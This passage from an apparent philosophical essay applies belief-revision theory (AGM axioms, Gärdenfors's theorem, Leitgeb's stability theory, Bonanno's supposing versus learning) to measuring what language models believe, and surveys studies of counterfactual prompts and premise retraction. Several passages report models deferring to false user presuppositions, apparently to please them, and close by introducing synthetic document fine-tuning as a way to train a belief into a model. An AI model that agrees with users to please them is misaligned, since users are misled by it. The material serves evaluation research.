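People often stop accepting conditionals when they learn something new. In another of Lindström's examples, someone thinks that if there is a storm tomorrow, the old oak tree will still stand, and then finds out that the tree has termites. They may stop accepting the conditional even though they keep all their earlier factual beliefs.

When a questioner adds a fact to the prompt, a language model may change which conditionals it endorses even if its other factual answers stay the same. This change does not necessarily make the model inconsistent, so the questioner should keep the answers from before and after the addition in separate tables.

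### Why Boolean belief sets escape the theorem

Bonanno avoids the theorem by allowing only Boolean sentences, those without conditionals, in K, so the Ramsey rule doesn't apply. We can then accept that G ⊆ K and H ⊆ K, because these inclusions now concern only beliefs such as r and n. They imply nothing about which conditionals the person accepts, so step 3 no longer works.

Bonanno's modal logic lets the agent believe conditionals without bringing the problem back, because only Boolean sentences can replace φ and ψ in the translated axioms. Axiom 4, for example, doesn't require the agent to keep believing a conditional when it supposes something new. Chandler and Booth similarly keep an agent's conditional beliefs in a different set from its other beliefs.

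The conflict can still return if we use a single revision frame for several belief sets. Suppose the frame has one state for each combination of weather in the two towns. In G, the person considers two states possible, one with rain and snow and one with only rain. In H, they consider two states possible, the same one with rain and snow and one with only snow. The supposition is again that r and n are not both true. The frame property for axiom 4 requires f to lead from the state with rain and snow to the state with only rain, because that is the only state in G where the supposition is true. For H, f must lead from the same state to the one with only snow, and no selection function can do both.

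Bonanno's representation theorem for revision isn't affected, because it provides a frame for one belief set at a time. But to model the same agent before and after it learns something, we need either a new selection function or extra copies of some states. Either way, which states are closest depends on what the agent currently believes.

Lindström makes this dependence part of the meaning of conditionals, so the same conditional can express different propositions for people with different beliefs. Someone who knows that Bizet was French, but not where Verdi came from, can truly say "If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Verdi was French." Someone who knows only that Verdi was Italian can truly say "If Bizet and Verdi were compatriots, Bizet was Italian." Lindström proves that with this change the Ramsey rule and the preservation condition can both hold without triviality. The account also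 covers conditionals inside other conditionals.

In *Iteration of Conditionals and the Ramsey Test*, Levi solves the problem differently, by denying that conditionals are true or false, which means they can't belong to a belief set. Giordano and colleagues instead keep conditionals in belief sets and reformulate the AGM axioms to allow for them.

Update avoids the theorem because it doesn't include axiom 4. Bonanno attributes this conclusion to Grahne, who added an update operator to a logic of conditionals. In the weather example, a fewest-changes rule leads from the state with rain and snow to both the state with only rain and the state with only snow. It does so whatever else the person considers possible, so we can use one selection function for G, H and K.

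### Conditional beliefs without conditionals

All of this assumes that accepting "if φ, then ψ" means believing that a sentence, φ > ψ, is true. Leitgeb (2007), in *Beliefs in conditionals vs. conditional beliefs*, argues that it could instead mean having a conditional belief in ψ given φ. This state of mind has two contents, φ and ψ, and is neither true nor false, whereas a belief in a conditional has a single content, which may be true or false.

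Leitgeb counts conditional beliefs as beliefs even though they can't be true or false. Leitgeb argues that they have the three features any belief needs: they have content, they help to determine behaviour, and they have an internal structure that represents their content. Leitgeb does not think a belief must also have exactly one content that is true or false.

This distinction gives another way to avoid Gärdenfors's theorem. *On the Ramsey Test without Triviality* (Leitgeb 2010) treats conditionals as describing nothing and having only the role in inference that the Ramsey rule gives them. On that approach, the Ramsey rule and the preservation condition both follow from the axioms, so there is no need to choose between them.

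Whether a language model believes conditionals in the ordinary sense or has only conditional beliefs also affects what we should say about f. If it believes conditionals, there may be a fact about whether it believes (e > p) ∨ (e > ¬p) that its answers to simple conditionals won't reveal. If it has only conditional beliefs, there is nothing of the form φ > ψ for it to join with "or". Its pools then contain all there is to know about its suppositions, and the seven selection functions for the ball machine are only different ways of representing them.

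### Lewis's result about probabilities

A similar problem arises for agents who believe things to different degrees. In 1976, Lewis proved that the probability that "if φ, then ψ" is true can't in general equal the probability of ψ given φ if the two must also be equal after the agent learns something new.

Suppose someone is about to roll a fair die. Let φ mean that it lands on an even number, and ψ that it lands on six. The probability of ψ given φ is 1/3, so φ > ψ should also have a probability of 1/3. But we can also work out its probability by considering what happens if we learn whether the die landed on six. If we learn that it did, the probability of ψ given φ becomes 1, and so does the probability of φ > ψ. If we learn that it didn't, both become 0. Since the chance of a six is 1/6, the overall probability of φ > ψ must be:

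(1/6 × 1) + (5/6 × 0) = 1/6

The two results agree only when φ makes no difference to the probability of ψ. So if a language model gives a probability of 1/3 to "if the die lands on an even number, it lands on six", we can treat this as a sensible conditional probability, but we can't in general treat such numbers as probabilities that a conditional is true. Ernest Adams based a logic of conditionals on conditional probability, an approach that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as covering conditionals that don't contain other conditionals. A conditional probability needs one antecedent and one consequent, so (e > p) ∨ (e > ¬p) doesn't have one. We therefore still need compound questions about f, even if we ask the model for probabilities.

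## Must a system believe everything that follows from its beliefs?

Axiom 1 requires an agent to accept whatever follows from what it already accepts. This seems harmless when the consequences are only a step or two away, as with the trains and the lights, but the Peano axioms, the standard basic principles about whole numbers, have consequences that take thousands of steps to prove. If beliefs are deductively closed, anyone who believes the axioms believes every theorem. *Sentences, Propositions and Logical Omniscience, or What does Deduction tell us?* (Parikh, 2007) calls the same result about knowledge absurd. A person with closed beliefs would already have the correct prime factors of every number and could break any code that relies on factoring being hard. Logicians call this the problem of logical omniscience.

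No computer program can tell, for every sentence of arithmetic, whether it follows from the Peano axioms, so no language model can have closed beliefs about arithmetic. Bonanno's belief sets are less demanding because they contain only sentences built with "not", "and" and "or". A program can always check whether one such sentence follows from a finite list of others, but this requires a satisfiability check, which can be very slow. For a similar reason, Almeida and Casals consider exact AGM revision infeasible for large applications.

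Closure also gives bad explanations of behaviour. *Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo 2021) describes a case in which Professor Moriarty threatens to set off a bomb unless John Watson solves a hard logic puzzle by noon. With seconds to go, Watson learns that the answer is on a note nearby. Looking at the note is clearly sensible, but if his beliefs are closed, he already believes the answer and looking is a waste of effort.

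Elga and Rayo show that we can't solve the problem by requiring belief in only the obvious consequences, because a long proof can consist entirely of obvious steps. An agent that believes the first line and everything that obviously follows from its beliefs must believe the second line, then the third, and so on to the end. So we must either explain closure in a way that doesn't make every believer omniscient, or give up part of it.

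### Commitment and performance

Levi (1999), in *Are Full Beliefs an Abstraction from Credal States?*, keeps closure but applies it to what a person is committed to believing. Someone's state of full belief consists of their firm convictions and everything those convictions commit them to. Whether they live up to these commitments is a question of performance, and they may fall short because of poor memory, limited computing power or emotional disturbance.

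Levi distinguishes three senses in which Jones may believe that Bill is Joe's father. Jones may be committed to believing it, be disposed to say yes if asked, or actually have said yes. If Jones then learns that Joe is married to Sue, he is at once committed to believing that Bill is Sue's father-in-law, even if he hasn't worked this out. When he does work it out, his performance improves but his commitments stay the same.

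On this view, K would be the closure of a language model's answers, and a missing consequence would be a failure of performance. But it is unclear what would bind a model to such commitments. Olsson (2006), in *The Pragmatism of Isaac Levi*, compares a commitment to believe with a promise, although Levi sees differences between them. A model can easily write "I promise", so we need better evidence of commitment. Levi holds that people who fall short of their commitments are obliged to try to do better, so we could point out a consequence that the model has missed and see whether it accepts the consequence or withdraws one of the answers that led to it. If it keeps endorsing the premises and rejecting the conclusion, it is hard to see what its commitment amounts to. Even a model that corrects itself may make the same mistake in the next conversation.

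Other people could also hold a model to what follows from its answers. If it tells a customer that every train stops at York and later denies that the 9.15 stops there, the customer can object. Skovgaard-Olsen's *The Problem of Logical Omniscience, the Preface Paradox, and Doxastic Commitments* uses a related distinction, from the philosopher Robert Brandom, between the commitments a speaker acknowledges and the further commitments that follow from them.

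This answer turns a description of what an agent believes into a norm about what it ought to believe. Levi accepts this and calls the theory prescriptive. He thinks models of rational belief are poor at predicting behaviour and useful mainly as standards for improving it. But we can't tell whether a language model has lied by comparing its answers with such a standard. Suppose a language model accepts the rules of multiplication but gives the wrong factors for a large number. Its answer conflicts with what the rules commit it to, but it may simply have miscalculated. Berto (2018), in *Simple Hyperintensional Belief Revision*, likewise objects that the appeal to commitment leaves us without a logic of what real agents believe.

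Olsson adds that a theory of commitments is empty unless taking on a commitment makes a person at least more likely to believe what they are committed to. We can test this in a language model by checking whether it endorses a conclusion more often when it endorses the premises. But this test measures the model's dispositions, and we use its commitments only to decide which dispositions to look for.

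Commitments are also of little use when a model's answers contradict one another, because the model is then committed to every sentence. Gärdenfors called this condition "epistemic hell", as Olsson notes. There seems to be no reasoned way out, since any reasoning would start from the inconsistent beliefs. Levi eventually concluded that people must escape by routine rather than deliberation.

### Beliefs in separate fragments

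In *Logic for Equivocators*, Lewis says he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. These beliefs contradict one another, but he did not believe everything, or even the conjunction of the three. On his account, different fragments of his belief system came into action in different situations. One fragment included the direction of the street, another the direction of the railway, and both included the belief that the two were parallel.

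Lewis counts a sentence as believed if it is in at least one fragment, and he is inclined to think that each fragment is closed, meaning that it contains everything that follows from the sentences in it. Whatever follows from a single belief is then also a belief. But φ and ψ may be in different fragments, so a person can believe each of them without believing "φ and ψ", which violates axiom 1.

If we extend the idea to suppositions, only one of the two versions of axiom 5b still holds. The version for belief sets requires only that K∗φ leave some sentence out, and it holds because no fragment contains a contradiction. The version for conditionals fails because an agent may accept "if φ, then ψ" in one fragment and "if φ, then not ψ" in another. We are left with a collection of belief sets, each of which can have its own frame. Lewis also mentions a stricter rule, which counts a sentence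 as believed only if it is in every fragment. The resulting belief set is closed, but it leaves out things that the person would say outright, such as which way the street runs.

Fragments also help explain cases with no contradiction. *Fragmented Models of Belief* (Egan 2021) describes Lucille, who cannot say what the youngest von Trapp child in *The Sound of Music* is called, but says yes at once when asked whether the name is Gretl. No single belief set explains both reactions. In another example, a power cut turns off the television, and the viewer goes upstairs to check email on a computer that needs the same electricity. The viewer would have accepted "if the power is out, the computer won't work", but didn't use it in deciding what to do.

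Elga and Rayo represent such people with an access table, which lists the information available to a person in each kind of situation. One of their crossword solvers knows how to spell "dreamt" but can't think of a word that ends in "mt". The word is available when the solver is writing an essay but not when looking at the blanks. In their theory, each shift of attention makes another batch of obvious consequences available. A person can therefore be capable of following every step of a proof but not believe the conclusion until they reach it.

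The danger is that a questioner can fit almost any set of answers by adding enough fragments. If every prompt gets its own fragment, a model can never fail axiom 7 or 8, because these compare answers to different suppositions. Elga and Rayo discuss a similar worry, that a table with very narrow conditions becomes a mere list of dispositions and explains nothing. Norby argues in *Against fragmentation* that talk of fragments, as philosophers commonly use it, doesn't refer to anything psychological. A questioner can reduce the danger by choosing the fragments before asking anything, for example one for each language, and testing each separately.

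Fragments don't remove omniscience completely either. If all the axioms that a proof uses are in the same closed fragment, so is the theorem.

### Beliefs limited by topic

People often respond differently to equivalent descriptions. In Berto's example, someone revises their beliefs differently on hearing that they have a 60% chance of succeeding than on hearing that they have a 40% chance of failing. Axiom 6 forbids this when the descriptions are logically equivalent, so Berto adds a second condition for belief. For an agent to believe ψ given φ, ψ must be true in all the most plausible worlds where φ is true, and the topic of φ must include the topic of ψ.

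The topic of a sentence is the combined topic of its atomic sentences, and "not", "and" and "or" add nothing to it. So an agent who supposes that the train is late accepts "the train is late" but not "the train is late or Ben chairs the meeting", because the supposition isn't about Ben.

Berto gives up axioms 1, 5a and 6 but keeps axiom 2 and the principle that an agent accepts "ψ and χ" on a supposition exactly when it accepts both ψ and χ on that supposition. On the supposition that the train is both late and not late, the agent accepts every sentence about whether the train is late, but no sentence about Ben.

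Bonanno's version of axiom 1 for conditionals still holds even though closure fails. If an agent accepts ψ and "either not ψ, or χ" on the supposition that φ, then χ must be on topic and true in all the selected worlds, so the agent accepts χ. This condition leads to full closure in Bonanno's logic only because another rule makes every logical truth a consequent of every supposition. A language model could therefore satisfy the condition without endorsing "if the train is late, Ben either chairs the meeting or doesn't".

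Berto's weaker theory still rules out some failures of axiom 6. "The train is late and it is raining" has the same topic as "it is raining and the train is late" and is true in the same worlds, so the theory can't represent a model's answers if they change when we swap the two halves.

The topic condition is too strict for learning a model's beliefs from conditionals. We usually ask about a late train to find out about something else, such as Ann's meeting. But the agent can't accept "if the train is late, Ann misses the meeting" unless we count the meeting as part of the topic of the train. According to Rossi and Rosenkranz, in *Topic-sensitivity and the hyperintensionality of knowledge*, a later account by Aybüke Özgün and Berto adds the topics that the agent already grasps. The agent can then accept the conditional. But if a language model grasps nearly every topic people write about,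 the condition excludes almost nothing, and the account again treats a model that grasps arithmetic as omniscient about it.

Rossi and Rosenkranz raise a further problem that affects accounts applying the same idea to knowledge, such as the one in *The Fundamental Problem of Logical Omniscience* (Hawke, Özgün and Berto 2019). A shape is chiral if no amount of turning and moving will make it match its mirror image, and trefoil knots are necessarily chiral. Suppose someone knows only that a shape is a trefoil knot or chiral. Since every trefoil knot is chiral, the disjunction is true in exactly the worlds where the shape is chiral, and its topic already includes chirality. On the account that Rossi and Rosenkranz criticise, the person is therefore in a position to know that the shape is chiral without any mathematics or expert advice.

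### Belief bases

A belief base is a set of sentences that need not contain everything that follows from it, or even be consistent. *A Semantics for Hyperintensional Belief Revision* names Hans Rott and Sven Ove Hansson as leading figures in philosophical work on belief bases. When a supposition conflicts with the base, the agent keeps as many of the sentences as it consistently can and adds the supposition. If it can do this in several ways, it accepts only what follows in every case.

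Two agents can have the same K but different bases. Suppose one agent's base contains "the light in Room A is on" and "the light in Room B is on", while the other's contains "the light in Room A is on" and "the lights match". The same sentences follow from both bases. But if the light in Room A were off, the first agent would still believe that the light in Room B is on, while the second would conclude it is off. This conditional can therefore distinguish the two agents, even if both answer direct questions with everything that follows from their bases and so give the same answers.

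If the base is consistent and we count everything that follows from it as belief, this method satisfies AGM axioms 1 to 7 but can break axiom 8. Stalnaker's composer example shows how. Let the base contain "Bizet was French", "Verdi was Italian" and "Satie was French". If the agent supposes that all three were compatriots, it can keep the first and third sentences, which makes everyone French, or only the second, which makes everyone Italian. Neither choice keeps everything the other does, so both remain possible, as they did when we compared sets of changes without counting them.

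If we count only the sentences in the base as beliefs, we give up axiom 1 completely. An agent could believe "Ann or Ben has the key" and "Ann does not have the key" without believing that Ben has it. *A Semantics for Hyperintensional Belief Revision* notes that the closure of a base still represents what the agent is committed to believe. Bases therefore fit well with Levi's distinction, since the agent can actually believe only the base, which is smaller than the set of its commitments. Almeida and Casals consider the theory of belief bases mature enough for programmers to start using it in real agents. For an existing language model, though, a questioner would have to guess which of the sentences it endorses are in the base.

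### High probability, lotteries and prefaces

A questioner who can get probabilities from a model may decide to count a sentence as believed if its probability is at least 0.9. Suppose that the model gives a probability of 0.95 to each of three independent claims. The probability that all three are true is then:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.857

The model believes each claim but not their conjunction. It still believes whatever follows from any one of the claims, because a consequence is at least as probable as the sentence it follows from. With a threshold, as with Lewis's fragments, beliefs are therefore not closed under conjunction, even though the model has a single coherent set of probabilities.

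The beliefs in this example are at least consistent, unlike those in the raffle with seven tickets, where a threshold of 85% let the model endorse "this ticket will lose" for every ticket, although one had to win. This is the philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because a large enough lottery causes the same problem for any threshold below 100%. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, for example, each ticket has a 99.9% probability of losing.

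David Makinson's preface paradox has the same form. An author believes every claim in a book but admits in the preface that there are probably mistakes. If the book makes 230 independent claims, each with a probability of 0.99, the probability of at least one mistake is just over 0.9, so the author also believes that at least one claim is false. A well-calibrated language model could be in the same position after answering 230 questions. If the questioner records all its answers and its admission that at least one is wrong as full beliefs, the table will fail the tolerance test.

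Levi denies that a probability of 1 is enough for full belief. If someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, the probability that they will eventually stop is 1, but they might go on forever. For Levi, fully believing something means ruling out any serious possibility that it is false. This avoids the lottery paradox, because any ticket might win. But it means that a questioner can't work out what a model fully believes just by checking which sentences have high probabilities.

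### Leitgeb's stability condition

Leitgeb's stability theory of belief keeps closure as well as a probability threshold, but lets the threshold depend on the agent's probabilities. Let X be the set of states where everything the agent believes is true. Leitgeb requires X to be stable, which means that its probability stays above one half on every supposition that is consistent with it and has a positive probability:

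P(X | Y) > 1/2 whenever X ∩ Y ≠ ∅ and P(Y) > 0

The agent then believes everything that is true throughout X, so its beliefs are closed, and the threshold is the probability of X itself.

If there are finitely many states and each has a positive probability, we can check stability without going through every supposition. The hardest test of X is the supposition that keeps only X's least probable state and all the states outside X. So X is stable exactly when each state in it is more probable than all the states outside it put together.

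For the three independent claims, there are eight states:

| False claims | Number of states | Probability of each state | Probability of this many false claims or fewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8574 | 0.8574 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.0451 | 0.9928 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.0024 | 0.9999 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The state where all three claims are true is stable by itself, because its probability of 0.8574 is more than the 0.1426 left over. If the agent takes this state as X, the threshold is about 0.857, and the agent believes all three claims and their conjunction. A more cautious agent could also include the states with one false claim, each of which has probability 0.0451, more than the remaining 0.0072. This agent believes that at most one claim is false but doesn't believe any of the three. The only stable sets are the four in the last column, so the agent can no longer use a threshold of 0.9.

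Stable sets are nested, so they rank the states by plausibility. Here, states with fewer false claims are more plausible. If the agent supposes that at least one claim is false, it believes that exactly one is, which has a conditional probability of about 0.95. Because stability produces such a ranking, the resulting conditional beliefs satisfy the AGM axioms.

The drawback is that what an agent believes depends on how we divide up the possibilities. If we give the lottery one state for each of the 1,000 tickets, no set that leaves out a state is stable, because all the states are equally probable. The agent therefore doesn't believe that ticket 7 will lose. But if we distinguish only between ticket 7 winning and losing, the agent believes it will lose. Leitgeb acknowledges this dependence on context but thinks the benefits outweigh it.

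This drawback may matter more to someone trying to find out what a language model believes. Suppose a questioner lists thirteen independent claims, and the model gives each a probability of 0.95. The probability that all thirteen are true is about 0.51, so the model can count as believing all of them. If the questioner adds a fourteenth independent claim with the same probability, the probability that all are true falls to about 0.49. The state where every claim is true is then no longer stable, and every stable set includes, for each claim, a state where that claim is false. So the model now counts as believing none of the fourteen, although its confidence in each of the original thirteen has not changed.

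## Is a premise in the prompt supposed or learned?

The axioms in the earlier sections are about what an agent accepts when it supposes something. But a language model may treat a premise in its prompt as something it has learned. If a questioner types "The train is late" and then asks about Ann's meeting, the answer may show how the model reacts to being told about the train, rather than what it believes on the supposition that the train is late. Bonanno cites an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2012), who found that supposing a claim seems to affect people's other judgements less than learning it, even when the claim fits what they already believe.

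### One function for supposing and another for learning

In *Supposing and learning*, Bonanno adds a function g to the Kripke-Lewis frame. It takes a state s and a non-empty event E, and returns a single state, g(s, E), which represents the agent's state of mind after learning E from a reliable source. The new belief set, K⊙φ, contains the sentences that are true in every state the agent then considers possible:

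ψ ∈ K⊙φ if and only if B(g(s, ‖φ‖)) ⊆ ‖ψ‖

Supposing φ leaves B(s) unchanged, because f only selects the φ-states closest to those in B(s). Learning φ moves the agent to a state that may have a different set of possibilities, and later suppositions start from that set.

Stalnaker's example of Private Jones shows the difference. The narrator believes that General Smith is the better judge of who is brave, that the general sends only brave men into battle, and that Jones is a coward, who would run away under fire. It follows that the general won't send Jones. Four states are enough to represent the story:

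| State | Where is Jones? | Is Jones a coward? | Does Jones run away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 | in camp | yes | no |
| w2 | in battle | yes | yes |
| w3 | in battle | no | no |
| w4 | in camp | no | no |

At first, the narrator considers only w1 possible. On the supposition that the general sends Jones into battle, f leads from w1 to w2, because the narrator can still think that Jones is a coward. The narrator therefore accepts that if the general sent Jones into battle, Jones would run away. In w2 the general has sent a coward, so on this supposition the narrator has to give up one of the beliefs about the general. But the narrator doesn't need to decide why the general sent Jones, which might have been by mistake or because there were too few brave soldiers. Bonanno takes from Levi the idea that a supposition needs no explanation, because we make it only for the sake of argument.

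If the narrator learns from a reliable source that the general has sent Jones into battle, the natural explanation is that the narrator was wrong about Jones, since the general is the better judge. So g leads from w1 to w3, where the narrator considers only w3 possible and believes that Jones will stand firm. Only the narrator's beliefs in w3 matter here, so Jones may still be a coward in fact. If the narrator then supposes that the general had kept Jones in camp, f leads from w3 to w4, where Jones is still brave.

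Stalnaker took the example to show two meanings of "if", one about how Jones is disposed to behave and the other about how the narrator would revise their beliefs. Bonanno takes both conditionals to be about the narrator's beliefs. On either view, the narrator can coherently think that Jones would run if the general sent him, and also be ready, on hearing that the general has sent him, to conclude that he won't run.

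### Which axioms survive

The story about Jones doesn't conflict with AGM axioms 3 and 4, because they require nothing when the agent has already ruled out φ. Bonanno uses another example to argue against them. The narrator knows that a friend, Steve, was at a neighbour's shrimp-and-lobster party. The narrator weakly believes that Steve is allergic to shellfish, but has no view about whether he ate anything. The narrator therefore believes that Steve either didn't eat or got sick. By axiom 4, the narrator must accept that if Steve ate, he got sick. But on learning that Steve did eat, the narrator might doubt the allergy instead.

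Bonanno proposes these axioms for learning:

| Learning axiom | Condition | Plain reading | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | K⊙φ is deductively closed | The agent believes whatever follows from its new beliefs. | AGM 1 |
| 2 | φ ∈ K⊙φ | The agent believes what it has learned. | AGM 2 |
| 3 | If φ ∈ K, then K⊙φ = K | Learning something the agent already believes changes nothing. | Replaces AGM 3; same form as KM 2 |
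| 4 | If ¬φ ∉ K and ψ ∈ K + φ, then ¬ψ ∉ K⊙φ | If the agent had not ruled out φ, it does not come to reject anything that follows from φ and its old beliefs. | Replaces AGM 4 |
| 5 | K⊙φ contains every sentence if and only if φ is a contradiction | Consistent news leads to consistent beliefs. | AGM 5 |
| 6 | If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, K⊙φ = K⊙ψ | Rewording the news makes no difference. | AGM 6 |
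| 7 | (K⊙φ) ∩ (K⊙ψ) ⊆ K⊙(φ ∨ ψ) | If the agent would believe something on learning φ and also on learning ψ, it would believe it on learning "φ or ψ". | New; same form as KM 7 |

Bonanno drops AGM axioms 7 and 8, which have no direct replacement, because they generalize axioms 3 and 4. He also changes the party story so that the narrator doesn't know whether Steve went. Supposing that Steve went, the narrator believes that he either didn't eat or got sick, so axiom 8 requires the narrator to accept that if Steve went and ate, he got sick. Again, someone who learned that Steve went and ate might doubt the allergy instead. The two versions of the story are counterexamples only to axioms 4 and 8.

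Under learning axiom 4, when people learn something they hadn't ruled out, at least one of the states they considered possible before must remain possible. Bonanno suggests that the narrator might even come to believe that Steve did not get sick, but this would break the axiom. The narrator believed that Steve either didn't eat or got sick, so on learning that he ate, the narrator must at least leave open that he got sick.

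Someone who reasons with probabilities could object that supposing and learning don't really differ here. Suppose the narrator is 90% confident in the allergy, and thinks the chance that Steve ate is 5% if he is allergic and 90% if he isn't. The probability that he is allergic, given that he ate, is then:

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 1/3

Given these numbers, the narrator shouldn't accept "if Steve ate, he got sick" even as a supposition. The conditional seems right only if we hold the allergy fixed and ignore what eating would tell us about it. "If Steve had eaten" encourages us to do this more than "if Steve ate" does, so anyone asking what a language model believes on a supposition should choose the wording carefully.

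The learning axioms all follow from the AGM axioms and from the KM axioms, so if a model's answers break a learning axiom, we can't excuse them by saying that the model was supposing the premise. But the learning axioms include nothing like AGM axioms 7 and 8, so suppositions give a stricter test.

### Five ways to give a model a premise

A questioner could put the premise about Jones to a language model in at least five ways:

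| Method | Example | What it plausibly measures | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional question | "If the general sent Jones into battle, would Jones run away?" | Supposing (f) | The model looks for an explanation, as if it had heard news. |
| Instruction to suppose | "Suppose the general sends Jones into battle. Does Jones run away?" | Supposing (f) | The model answers about the actual world or makes up a story. |
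| Assertion | "The general has sent Jones into battle. Will Jones run away?" | Learning (g), if the model trusts the user | The model disbelieves the user, or agrees only to please them. |
| Presupposition | "How far will Jones run now that the general has sent him into battle?" | Learning (g), if the model accepts the premise | The model goes along with the premise without accepting it. |
| Training | Further training on documents that describe Jones in battle | Learning (g) | The model only imitates the documents. |

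Mixing these methods can make a coherent model look inconsistent. Suppose the model answers that Jones would run away if the general sent him, but that he won't run away now that the general has sent him. If the questioner records both answers as conditionals with the same antecedent, the pair breaks axiom 5b and no frame fits it, even though the story's narrator would answer the same way. In the Steve example, a questioner may record a false violation of axiom 4 by first asking whether Steve either didn't eat or got sick, then asserting that he ate and asking whether he got sick.

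The questioner should also choose how to separate answers about supposing from answers about learning before asking anything. Otherwise, someone who finds a contradiction could always remove it by moving one of the answers to the other group.

Asserting a premise in the prompt measures learning only if the model has reason to believe the premise. Bonanno's g is for reliable information, and a model that knows Paris is the capital of France has good reason to reject a user's claim that the capital is London. If it rejects the claim, its answers break learning axiom 2, but this doesn't make the model incoherent.

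Role-play is a problem for every method. A model that treats "Suppose the general sends Jones into battle" as the opening of a story might have Jones find his courage, because characters in war stories often do. That answer would reflect how stories go rather than what the model believes would happen. Deference to the user is a particular problem when the prompt asserts or presupposes φ. A model that agrees with φ because the user seems to believe it can look as if it has learned φ, even though it would switch if the next user said the opposite.

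### When the premise conflicts with what the model knows

To suppose something false, a model has to set aside one thing it knows and keep using the rest. Yamin, Ghosal and Wilder (2025), in *Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning?*, ask which country the Eiffel Tower would be in if Paris were in Italy. To answer "Italy", a model must drop the belief that Paris is in France but keep the belief that the tower is in Paris.

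Yamin and colleagues tested this ability with causes and effects. Each prompt told the model to assume that one event causes another, then asked a yes-or-no question about causes, so guessing would be right half the time. They compared four kinds of premise, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 did about equally well as each other on most of them:

| Premise | Example | Accuracy without extra training |
|---|---|---|
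| Repeats what the model knows | Assume heavy rain causes flooding. Does it cause damage to infrastructure? | 90% to 100% |
| Adds something new | Assume heavy rain causes Timmy to eat vegetables. Does it improve Timmy's health? | 60% to 75% |
| Contradicts what the model knows | Assume heavy rain causes deserts to expand. Does it help cacti to grow? | near 50% |
| Is irrelevant | Assume fatty food causes heart attacks. Does heavy rain cause flooding? | high, and nearly perfect for GPT-5 |

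Training GPT-4o on 160 further examples raised its accuracy with new information to about 90%, but helped only slightly with contradictory premises. Yamin and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on an artificial network of facts. When later trained on counterfactual questions, these models learned to repeat whatever the premise mentioned, and never did well when the premise was irrelevant. Models whose original training included counterfactual questions throughout came close to 100% accuracy.

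The result near 50% doesn't show that the models had incoherent beliefs. The researchers report that the answers switched between following the premise and following what the models already knew. This suggests that the models had no stable view on these suppositions. But the models couldn't answer that they were unsure, and the axioms don't always require the answer scored as correct. For example, someone who supposes that heavy rain makes deserts expand could reasonably still believe that too much water kills cacti. GPT-4o and GPT-5 are also more than a year old, so current models may do better.

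The wording of a premise can affect whether a model follows it, even when the content stays the same. In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) worded 3,462 false claims in 19 ways and analysed the responses of 16 fairly small models. After a sentence such as "Suppose London is the capital of France", they asked whether London was the capital and, separately, whether Paris was. They counted a model as following the premise only if it said yes to London and no to Paris. Suppositions, commands to remember the claim and appeals to authority ranked higher than chance would predict, while hedged claims and reports of someone else's belief ranked lower.

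If a prompt says "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks whether London is the capital, a model may answer yes without having changed its beliefs. AGM axiom 2 requires that answer if the question falls under the supposition, but the answer is wrong if the question is about the real world. The prompt doesn't make clear which is meant, so it is safer to put the supposition and the question in the same sentence.

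Counterfactuals also ranked low in this study, but that doesn't show that models fail to suppose false things. Du and colleagues' counterfactuals put the false claim in the consequent, for example that if Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France. A model can suppose the part about Berlin and still sensibly reject the part about London.

Longer premises have more influence too. In *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), replacing a one-sentence false statement with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens (words or parts of words) made all 31 models more likely to give the answer that fitted the passage, with a median increase in probability of 0.19. If a table mixes one-sentence premises with paragraph-long ones, differences between the answers may come from the length of the premises.

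### Presuppositions and deference

Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, tested how models respond when a user takes a claim for granted. They collected about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge, and used five queries for each, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with evidence for the claim. They tested six models, both with and without reasoning (writing out intermediate steps before answering).

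Reasoning raised overall accuracy by about 2 to 11 percentage points, but the models still failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, and 37% to 70% for the strongest queries. One proposed explanation is that models may treat agreement as what the user wants.

These failures don't show that the models had learned the false claims. The two strongest kinds of query ask for writing that supports the claim, and a model can write a one-sided article without believing the claim. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read 240 responses that supported false claims, along with the reasoning behind them, and in 57% of them the model had expressed uncertainty in its reasoning.

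Reasoning also made the models less likely to stay neutral. On claims that were partly true and partly false, GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, correctly stayed neutral 26% of the time without reasoning, but only 8% of the time with a medium amount of reasoning. Anyone who wants to know when a model has no view should therefore include "no view" as an explicit answer option.

### Taking a premise back

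When people stop supposing something, they should have the same beliefs as before. But *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (Park, Lim and Choi, 2026) found that withdrawing a premise from a model can have unwanted effects. If a questioner tells a model to forget one premise and then gives it another in the same conversation, the withdrawal may therefore affect the model's later answers.

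In one experiment, ten open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters had to choose a candidate by a simple rule: take the one with priority or, if nobody has priority, the one with the highest score. One candidate, B, had priority, and the models always chose B. The user then withdrew the statement that B had priority. If another candidate had the highest score, the models switched to that candidate 93.1% of the time. But if B had the highest score, and so was still the right choice, they chose B only 46.7% of the time. Asking for a short explanation with the answer raised this to 74.5%.

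Many of the models seem to have taken the withdrawal as a reason to reject B. In AGM theory, giving up a belief is different from coming to believe its negation, and a conclusion that loses one reason still stands if another is enough. When Park and colleagues told five of the models to review the remaining evidence, accuracy in cases where the answer should have stayed the same rose by only 3.2 percentage points, averaged over this task and three others.

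The study didn't compare these answers with answers from new conversations that didn't mention B's priority, so it doesn't show how much the earlier conversation affected the model's answers. But it shows that telling a model to disregard a premise may not restore its earlier answers. Starting a new conversation for each question is safer.

### Training a premise into the model

Training seems closest to learning, because afterwards the questioner can ask about Jones without mentioning the battle in the prompt. One method is synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model further on AI-written documents that treat φ as true.

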